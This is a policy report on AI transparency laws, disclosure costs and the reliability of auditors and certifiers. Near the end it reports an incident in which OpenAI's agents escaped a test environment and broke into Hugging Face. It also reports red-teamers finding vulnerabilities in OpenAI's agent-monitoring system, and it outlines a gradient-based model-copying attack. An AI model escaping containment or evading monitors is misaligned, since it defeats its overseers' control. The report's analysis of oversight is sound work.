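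Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching for audits up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Almost all of those 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though the law does not necessarily cover that software. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

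Many of the audits were also incomplete, because applicants often don't state their sex or race. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 people who didn't state their sex, and advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below four-fifths.

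New York's state comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to start investigations, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

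### Medical devices with approval but little public information

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more leverage than a city department, because many manufacturers cannot sell a medical device until the FDA has approved or cleared it. The agency then publishes a summary of the evidence. Researchers scored 1,012 of these summaries, for AI devices reviewed up to December 2024, on 17 categories covering the model's development and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17.

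In 2021 the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice, which encourage giving users clear information. Scores after that averaged 0.88 points higher, but most of the categories were still empty. Some of the increase might have happened without the principles, as manufacturers and reviewers became more familiar with AI.

FDA reviewers can read confidential material that never appears in the summary, so a low score does not mean that the FDA approved a device without seeing the evidence. But a hospital comparing two devices that detect tumours has to rely on what the manufacturers are willing to tell it.

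The public record also contains few of the trials wanted by people who would judge AI by its results. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials and published studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. HealthDay reports that they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve studies had posted results, and three had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some. Even so, a manufacturer can get an AI device through review without showing in a public trial that patients do better.

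### Changes to safety frameworks

In principle, SB 53's rules on safety frameworks let readers notice when a company weakens a promise. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested how easy that is by comparing successive versions of developers' frameworks with the companies' statements about the changes.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts "will" test a model before release, then changes "will" to "may" in the next version. Zhu counts this as a material change because it weakens the promise. If the company discloses the weakening in its announcement, the change is announced. If the announcement mentions only an "updated approach to outside testing", the change is partly announced, and if it leaves out the subject, the change is silent.

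By this method, companies did not announce 30% of material changes and only partly announced another 34%. A reader who relied on the companies' own accounts would have learned what had changed, and in which direction, in the remaining 36% of cases. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. That figure is probably a little high, because Zhu counted a change as weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. An AI system coded the documents first and Zhu reviewed about a third of its coding individually, but no other person coded the documents independently.

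These results do not measure compliance with SB 53. The collection includes frameworks from before the law took effect, and a company can obey the law without listing every change. A general justification may be enough, even if readers cannot match it to particular sentences. Zhu proposes that the law also require a list of changes. Anthropic has gone further since version 2.2 of its main framework, publishing a marked-up copy of each revision, although readers still have to decide which edits matter. xAI published no account of its changes for any of its four revisions in the collection.

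Anthropic is less open about a separate compliance framework, whose wording closely follows SB 53. The framework's list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from its website, so readers can't check the list against them.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that some of the reports required by SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice are private, so outsiders can't judge how complete those reports are.

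### Weak duties and weak enforcement

The figures for voluntary and compulsory disclosure cannot be compared directly. A score of 40 on the index measures how much a company says about a hundred subjects, while New York's 5% is the share of employers that posted one document, which some of them were not required to post. The law did produce information that the public would probably not have had otherwise, including the 116 audits. But companies were selective under both systems. AI developers publish capability tests more readily than risk evaluations, and employers post good impact ratios more readily than bad ones. A legal duty does little to change this if companies can decide whether it applies to them.

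When a law produces little disclosure, the duty may be weak, the enforcement may be weak, or both. A duty is weak if companies can meet it fully and still tell the public very little. The FDA's review seems to be an example of a weak duty. The agency can keep a device off the market, so manufacturers have a strong reason to give its reviewers what they ask for. But the public summaries are thin because no rule requires more detail, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not make them fuller.

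Enforcement of New York's law is weak. City officials missed most of the possible problems in documents they had already read, so violations can go unpunished. The law's requirements are also weak. An auditor can follow them and still leave out any racial group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that 20% of impact ratios were missing for this reason.

Outsiders can't tell whether the law's scope or employers' noncompliance is the bigger problem without knowing how many employers the law covers. If it covered 10% of the 391 employers, about 39 should have posted audits, and the 18 that did would be nearly half of them. If it covered 50%, about 196 should have posted audits, and fewer than one in ten did. Legislators should widen the law's scope in the first case, and the city should start issuing fines in the second.

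A compulsory register would show how many employers use hiring software, because each would have to file an entry, even if only to explain why it claimed to be exempt. The EU's AI Act will impose a similar duty for high-risk uses, since a provider that claims an exemption must still register its system. With such a register, an investigator could pick out doubtful exemptions instead of searching hundreds of websites.

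SB 53 has a similar gap. Its coverage depends on the computing power used in training, but only IBM and Writer told the index's researchers how much their final training runs had used. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe used the most computing power. For a model near the threshold, the public may not know whether a missing report is a violation. Registration in New York and Illinois should make it clearer which developers those states' laws cover.

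Training data is a good test of what legal duties achieve, because companies disclosed so little about it when disclosure was voluntary. The EU now requires a training-data summary, and California's AB 2013 also requires disclosure. Wan and colleagues expect any effect of the EU duty to be measurable in future editions of their index. If scores for training data stay close to 15%, the next step would be to check whether companies have published the summaries. Missing summaries would suggest weak enforcement, while summaries too vague to earn points would suggest that the duty itself requires too little.

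New York may provide a cleaner test sooner, because the city has promised to enforce its law more actively while the duty has not changed. If many more employers post audits after the first serious investigations, the main problem was weak enforcement. If employers mostly reply that the law does not cover them, and investigators agree, the city will need a different law.

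## What disclosure costs a developer

Developers disclose least about how they build their models and what could go wrong with them. Some may be hiding poor work, but secrecy can also have a legitimate commercial purpose. Disclosure may help competitors copy a model or judge how advanced it is, help attackers get around its defences, and give copyright owners grounds to sue. It also takes staff time. A developer can disclose information about a complex model without switching to an interpretable one, so any accuracy lost by switching is a separate issue. The weight these reasons deserve depends on what the developer would disclose and to whom.

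### Copying a model through its explanations

Some explanations reveal enough about a model for a rival to copy it. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies gradients, which show how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. If a lender used a linear model with thirty inputs, a single gradient explanation would therefore reveal all thirty weights. A rival that saw only the model's scores would need about thirty scores to work out the same weights.

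Milli and colleagues also proved a result for a small neural network with one layer of hidden units. Each unit combines the inputs and affects the output only when its combined value is positive. The gradient therefore stays constant until a change in the inputs switches a unit on or off. Their method uses those switches:

1. Choose a random line through the space of possible inputs and search along it for a point where the gradient changes.
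2. Subtract the gradient on one side of that point from the gradient on the other. The difference gives the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their sign.
3. Repeat this for every unit, then solve a set of linear equations to find the signs.

For a network with h hidden units, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of inputs. Someone who sees only outputs needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as h times the number of inputs. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, h log h is under 700 and h times the number of inputs is 100,000, although both figures leave out constant factors.

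The proof doesn't cover larger networks, but a rival can train a copy of one to match whatever gradients it collects. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, reports that Milli and colleagues needed 10 gradient queries to train a copy to 95% accuracy on a simple image task, compared with 1,000 queries when each returned only a label. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold.

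All of this assumes that the copier can choose the inputs and query the model freely. A rejected loan applicant gets one explanation, usually a few reasons from a standard form, and a competitor would have to submit a long series of false applications to collect many more. A bank that licenses the model could copy it more easily. The risk of copying therefore gives a vendor good reason to limit queries and withhold raw gradients, but it is a weak reason to refuse to explain individual decisions and no reason to withhold error rates by group.

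Simpler explanations can also leak information if someone collects enough of them. *SoK* describes an attack that recovers decision trees exactly from counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have altered the result.

Developers of language models have a similar worry, because competitors can train their own models on the output. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company gave competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the unedited text. These are reasons not to show the full reasoning to every user, but they don't justify hiding it from an auditor who has no competing model.

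### What a safety warning tells competitors

A developer that warns about a dangerous capability also reveals that it has built a model with that capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Software makers learned from the announcement that they had flaws to fix, but competitors also learned something about Anthropic's progress.

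In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models this problem with two laboratories. If the first finds proof of a danger in its own model, it must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning lets outside defenders reduce the danger but doesn't directly disclose how advanced the first laboratory is. The second laboratory has to guess this before deciding whether to speed up its own research.

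In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, compared with 10% of those that don't. If the rival speeds up, it gains 10 if the first laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. It loses 3 in either case, plus another 3 from added risk if the danger is real. With no news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up. If it learned of a randomly chosen danger, it would expect to gain 1 (0.7 × 10 − 6).

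Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a faster rival, so they publish fewer of their warnings. The rival takes this into account and estimates a 60% chance that a laboratory that publishes a warning is advanced, which leaves it indifferent between speeding up and waiting. Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets laboratories warn defenders without telling the rival.

| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel as well |
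|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18.2% | 31.3% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger they have found | 28.3% | 32.6% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 60.6% | 8.3% |
| Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | −0.16 |

Without any warnings, the risk of an accident is 3.6%, so even the better arrangement has a modest effect. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, not to estimate how real laboratories behave. Some evidence suggests that developers respond to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumours were about mathematics, and the public record does not show whether Anthropic's warning changed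 any competitor's plans.

The example can also help compare two laws. When a danger exists, public warnings let defenders cut the accident risk by 3 percentage points, but a faster rival adds 4. A law that forced every laboratory to publish the dangers it found would always make the rival speed up, and the overall risk would rise by 0.2 points. A law that instead required confidential reports to defenders would lower the overall risk by 0.4 points if those reports cut the risk by 2 points in each dangerous case. Publication would be safer only if it let defenders cut the risk by more than 6 points in each such case. This supports keeping some reports on frontier models confidential, provided they reach people who can fix the problem.

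### Helping attackers

Information about how a developer protects a system can help attackers. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested 181 image classifiers in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that attackers did better when their approach matched the developer's choice of whether to defend the model. Disclosing even whether a model has defences can therefore sometimes make it less secure.

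The experiments show that even a small, apparently harmless fact can help an attacker. But they covered only one kind of attack on one kind of model, so they don't show how much a developer of language models would lose by describing its safeguards. A developer could keep such facts from the public and still let an evaluator test the safeguards and publish an overall judgement. Security is a much weaker reason for withholding a model's intended uses or its accuracy for different groups.

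### Lawsuits over training data

Publishing a list of training data can show copyright owners that a developer used their work. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the average score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7% in about six months, while scores rose in every other area. It attributes the drop to legal risk, since the data may include copyrighted, private or illegal material. This is plausible, but the companies did not give it as their reason. The set of companies also changed between the two editions.

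Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). If publishing a list of sources raised the chance of a claim that large by one percentage point, the expected cost to the developer would be $15 million, probably far more than the cost of writing the list.

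For a legislator, however, this is a poor argument for secrecy. If a developer has used pirated books, hiding the fact saves it money at the authors' expense. Legislators have more reason to worry about the cost of defending against weak claims and about exposing private information in the data. Publishing a summary of sources poses less privacy risk than releasing the data, but the summary may be too vague for an author to tell whether a particular book is included.

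### The cost of compliance

Documentation costs money even if nobody copies the model or sues. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act estimated that, for a high-risk system costing about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these come to between 5% and 9% of the system's cost.

Critics thought the European Commission's estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act was far too low. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that compliance for one high-risk system could cost a small or medium-sized company up to €400,000. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the cost study behind the Commission's figures, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the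 high figure included setting up a complete quality management system, which many companies already have.

Both sides may be right about different companies. An established vendor of medical software already has most of the procedures, while a start-up selling its first hiring tool may have none. A vendor with more customers can also spread the cost more widely. If it spends €14,500 on a credit model and sells it to fifty banks, the cost is €290 per bank, but a vendor with one customer has to recover the whole amount from that customer.

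All these estimates are for the 2021 proposal, which legislators later changed, and most of the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The figures also cover duties other than transparency, such as managing risks and arranging human oversight, so they probably overstate the cost of disclosure alone. But they leave out any losses from copying or lawsuits.

### A trade secret and a €10 phone contract

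When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, someone has to decide whether the claim is justified. The main European ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic it had used. Dun & Bradstreet replied that, because of trade-secret protection, it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

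The information the company had given her was puzzling. It said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

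The CJEU, by contrast, ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in clear and concise language. A company cannot meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is too complicated. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

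This would be a counterfactual explanation, like the missed payment in the earlier loan example. The applicant would learn something useful without the lender having to publish its model, so explanation and secrecy conflict less than companies often suggest. However, the applicant still could not tell whether the explanation was true.

If a company believes the required information includes a trade secret, the ruling obliges it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. It has to do this case by case, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

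This procedure protects genuine secrets without letting the company judge its own claim. Staff at data protection authorities have a legal duty of confidentiality that continues after they leave. An official who has the formula can also compare it with the explanation. That would have been useful in this case because the score sent to the customer contradicted the refusal.

But the procedure depends on officials having the time and expertise to understand a credit model. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* that the ruling adds to authorities' work and leaves open when and how companies should consult them. A customer may also have to persist for years. In this case, more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's answer.

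### A trade secret and a prison sentence

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin was much more favourable to secrecy, in a case with far more at stake. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years in confinement.

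Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, treated how it weighed each factor as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument. It pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as past arrests. He could correct any wrong answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were inaccurate. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the decision was unanimous and that the developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.

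Checking the inputs would catch a mistyped number of arrests but not a badly designed formula. An applicant in the loan example could confirm having high debt and a missed payment without learning that the model penalizes the combination much more than either alone. Loomis could dispute his scores only by offering other evidence, since he could not show where the calculation had gone wrong.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. The score cannot determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Reports that include a score must also warn judges of four things:

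- The developer has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

These warnings may stop a judge from relying too heavily on a score, but they don't help the judge decide whether a particular score is wrong.

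The CJEU was interpreting a law that specifically grants access to information about automated decisions, whereas the Wisconsin court was deciding whether Loomis's sentence was unconstitutional. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Still, the European procedure would have suited Loomis's complaint, because Northpointe could have shown its formula to the judge and a defence expert under a confidentiality order, without revealing it to competitors.

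### Cheaper ways to disclose

Developers can avoid many of these costs by limiting who receives sensitive information. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that security and competition can be arguments against transparency. They suggest that in some cases developers could disclose information only to a government agency or a credible auditor. But they think policymakers should often prioritize publication, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.

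A confidential audit can combine some of the benefits of disclosure and secrecy. A vendor of credit models could let an auditor run unlimited tests on the vendor's premises, then publish the error rates for each group. Competitors would see the results but not the gradients or the formula. However, an audit does not reduce the cost of documentation, and the auditor's fee adds to it. An audit may not prevent lawsuits either, because a court could order the developer to hand over the auditor's findings.

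Delaying disclosure works best for information that becomes less sensitive with time. Anthropic announced in April that its model had found software vulnerabilities, but it sent the details of unpatched flaws to the people responsible for fixing them. Once users have installed the fixes, publishing the details is much less dangerous. Delay works less well for a model's error rates, because a bank needs those before it buys the model.

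Developers or regulators can also combine information before publishing it. An annual total of safety incidents can show legislators whether a problem is growing without identifying the companies involved. Because the total doesn't identify companies, a customer cannot use it to choose between two developers.

### What developers gain by being open

Openness can also help developers sell their products. In the 2024 index, companies earned 89% of the available points for describing their models' capabilities and for providing documentation for businesses that build on them. The researchers think companies disclose this because it makes their models easier to use and more appealing to customers. Government buyers can ask for more, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that they need information about an AI system to buy it responsibly. A vendor that refuses to provide any could therefore lose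 public contracts.

Some secrets also seem to be worth very little. When the index's researchers asked companies to report on themselves, six disclosed new information about the computing power used for training. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and both AI21 Labs and Writer revealed their models' carbon emissions. The companies probably would not have given researchers this information for free if they had expected to lose much by it. They may have kept quiet before mainly because nobody had asked.

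The same companies were much less willing to disclose the sources of their training data. Only one of the 14 developers, a partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, earned points for disclosing who created its training data, the data's copyright and licence status, and whether the data contained personal information. Customers reward developers for explaining how to use a model, but an author who wants to know whether a developer copied their book is usually not a customer. Commercial benefits are therefore unlikely to persuade developers to disclose the information that could cost them most.

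## Whether certifiers can be relied on

A developer can show a certifier information it will not publish, such as the sources of its training data. Everyone else then has to trust the certifier, which the developer usually chooses and pays. Certifiers have a short-term incentive to be lenient, because strict ones may lose clients, but buyers should eventually ignore a certificate that everybody gets, which gives certifiers a long-term reason to be strict. AI certification is too new to show which incentive is stronger, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

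### Privacy seals for websites

TRUSTe was the best-known American issuer of privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other popular sites, using ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

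| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In this sample, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so sites with the seal were less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

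Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and users' complaints, so bad sites could pass fairly easily. They also had more to gain from a seal, since a famous retailer hardly needs one, while a site that sends junk mail may need one to persuade anyone to sign up. Similarly, in the lemons example, a certificate was worth 60 to the vendor of a bad credit model but at most 20 to the vendor of a good one.

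TRUSTe was also slow to punish members. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy sites on its full membership list rose from zero in January 1998, when it had 28 members, to 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he calculated this trend by assuming that sites had not changed their behaviour.

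TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first released them. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change its policies or practices first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gives that objection some weight. But harsh ratings would explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor was especially harsh on the kind of site that wants a seal. Edelman tested one version of this by comparing only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did worse.

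TRUSTe's 12% refusal rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If it refused 120 of 1,000 applicants and 5.4% of the other 880 were untrustworthy, it certified about 48 untrustworthy sites. If all 120 refused sites were also untrustworthy, almost 17% of applicants were untrustworthy. If the refusals had nothing to do with trustworthiness, 5.4% were. Either way, the applicants were less trustworthy than websites in general, as adverse selection predicts.

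Visitors may also have misunderstood what the seal meant. TRUSTe checked whether a site followed its own privacy policy, which could allow the site to share email addresses widely. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and signing up for them brought 485 emails a week. Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that it kept its seal for at least 13 months. Customers could make a similar mistake if they assume that certification of an AI developer's management system means somebody has tested its models.

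BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, accepted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Three (1%) of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites there would have been about seven, but the difference is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman estimates that those certified by BBBOnLine were more likely to be untrustworthy than others, though that difference isn't significant either. BBBOnLine was also slow, with a backlog of applicants and only 631 certificates issued, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants. The study is good evidence that a lax certifier can mislead people, but it does little to show that a strict one does much better.

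### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in India provides better evidence about what makes auditors honest. Highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer from this gap that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

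Working with the state regulator, they randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

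Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit 29% of the time. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned the truth, made the biggest cuts.

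The old system's rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and allowed the regulator to ban them for false reports. The trial therefore suggests that professional licences and rotation do little when clients choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. Without repeat visits, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

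AI certifiers face much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors, but the trial's repeat visits may be harder to copy. A second assessor could recalculate a credit model's error rates from the same loan records, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings. If two assessors disagree about whether an explanation is "sufficiently transparent", however, nobody can say which of them was inaccurate, so a regulator cannot pay them for accuracy. Random assignment also requires several qualified assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few AI assessors are yet interchangeable.

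### What the notified body inspected in the PIP case

Even an honest assessor can miss a fraud if it never examines the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

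A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have found the problem by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the CJEU ruled that European law had required the notified body to examine the design documents, assess the quality system and carry out periodic inspections. It had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read business records. If it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps, but PIP hid such evidence from it. The EU has since required notified bodies for higher-risk medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

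Notified bodies for facial recognition systems examine a quality system and technical documentation. A dishonest vendor could document one set of training data and use another, just as the breast implant maker PIP declared one silicone and used another. To catch this, an assessor might compare the documents with the vendor's training logs and data-purchase records. It could also test the version customers are using instead of one the vendor prepared for the assessment.

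### How much access assessors need

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit. They varied the auditor's computing power, how many questions it could ask a model, and how much of the model's internal activity it could see.

| Task | What helped most | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Queries and computing power | Seeing inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
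| Detect a developer that passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another | Access to the model's internal activity | With only the final predictions, the auditor did no better than guessing |
| Detect lies by a language model | Access to one internal layer | 100 transcripts with that layer (AUC 0.92) beat 3,000 without it (0.90) |

The first result suggests that an assessor can measure differences between groups in credit scoring without seeing a vendor's formula, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse that kind of audit. But the second result shows that a vendor could cheat by supplying false answers, which an assessor who sees only the final predictions may not notice. Both results come from small models with five inputs. In the second simulation, the developer took both the answer and the internal activity from the wrong input. An auditor who could see that activity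 did better than guessing, perhaps because the early layers carry information about the input that is lost in the final prediction.

With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other types. A certifier with full access to a language model could therefore still be unable to vouch for its honesty.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessors of frontier models can only send queries to a model and read its outputs. Developers rarely let them start more than a few weeks before release, and hardly ever show them training data or the model's internal workings. Assessors also have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developers' own safety teams.

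Outside evaluators can have limited access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that three METR researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

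OpenAI has since allowed a harder test. METR reports that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that evaluators can get deep access and publish unwelcome results, but developers can also refuse. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who test models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

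### Who controls the report

An assessor that depends on a developer for its next assignment may soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as implicit, and they have no measure of how often it changes a report. Contracts can more directly limit what assessors say. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

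The companies dispute parts of this account. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

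Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, especially from "embedded" evaluators who work inside the company. One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one client and leave fewer evaluators available.

Developers can protect secrets without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. This is a reasonable compromise, although a company could still withhold the evidence needed to make a criticism convincing.

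Evaluators can have other conflicts. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns against letting the same firm act as auditor and consultant, since it might assess its own advice. Government evaluators don't need developers' fees, but they may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials had asked staff at the US government's AI evaluation centre to report informally to a White House office. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) notes that critics have attacked some private evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk.

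### Licences, liability and insurance

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier models. They want more assessors, an accreditation programme, and an "auditor of auditors" like the US body that oversees public companies' auditors. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

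Licensing lets a regulator remove bad assessors. Gujarat's regulator had that power too, but it lacked the repeat measurements that would have shown who deserved to lose a licence. Licensing is also difficult while the criteria are new, because an exam can test whether assessors know the current methods but not whether those methods work. Strict entry requirements will also keep out some of the new assessors that the field needs.

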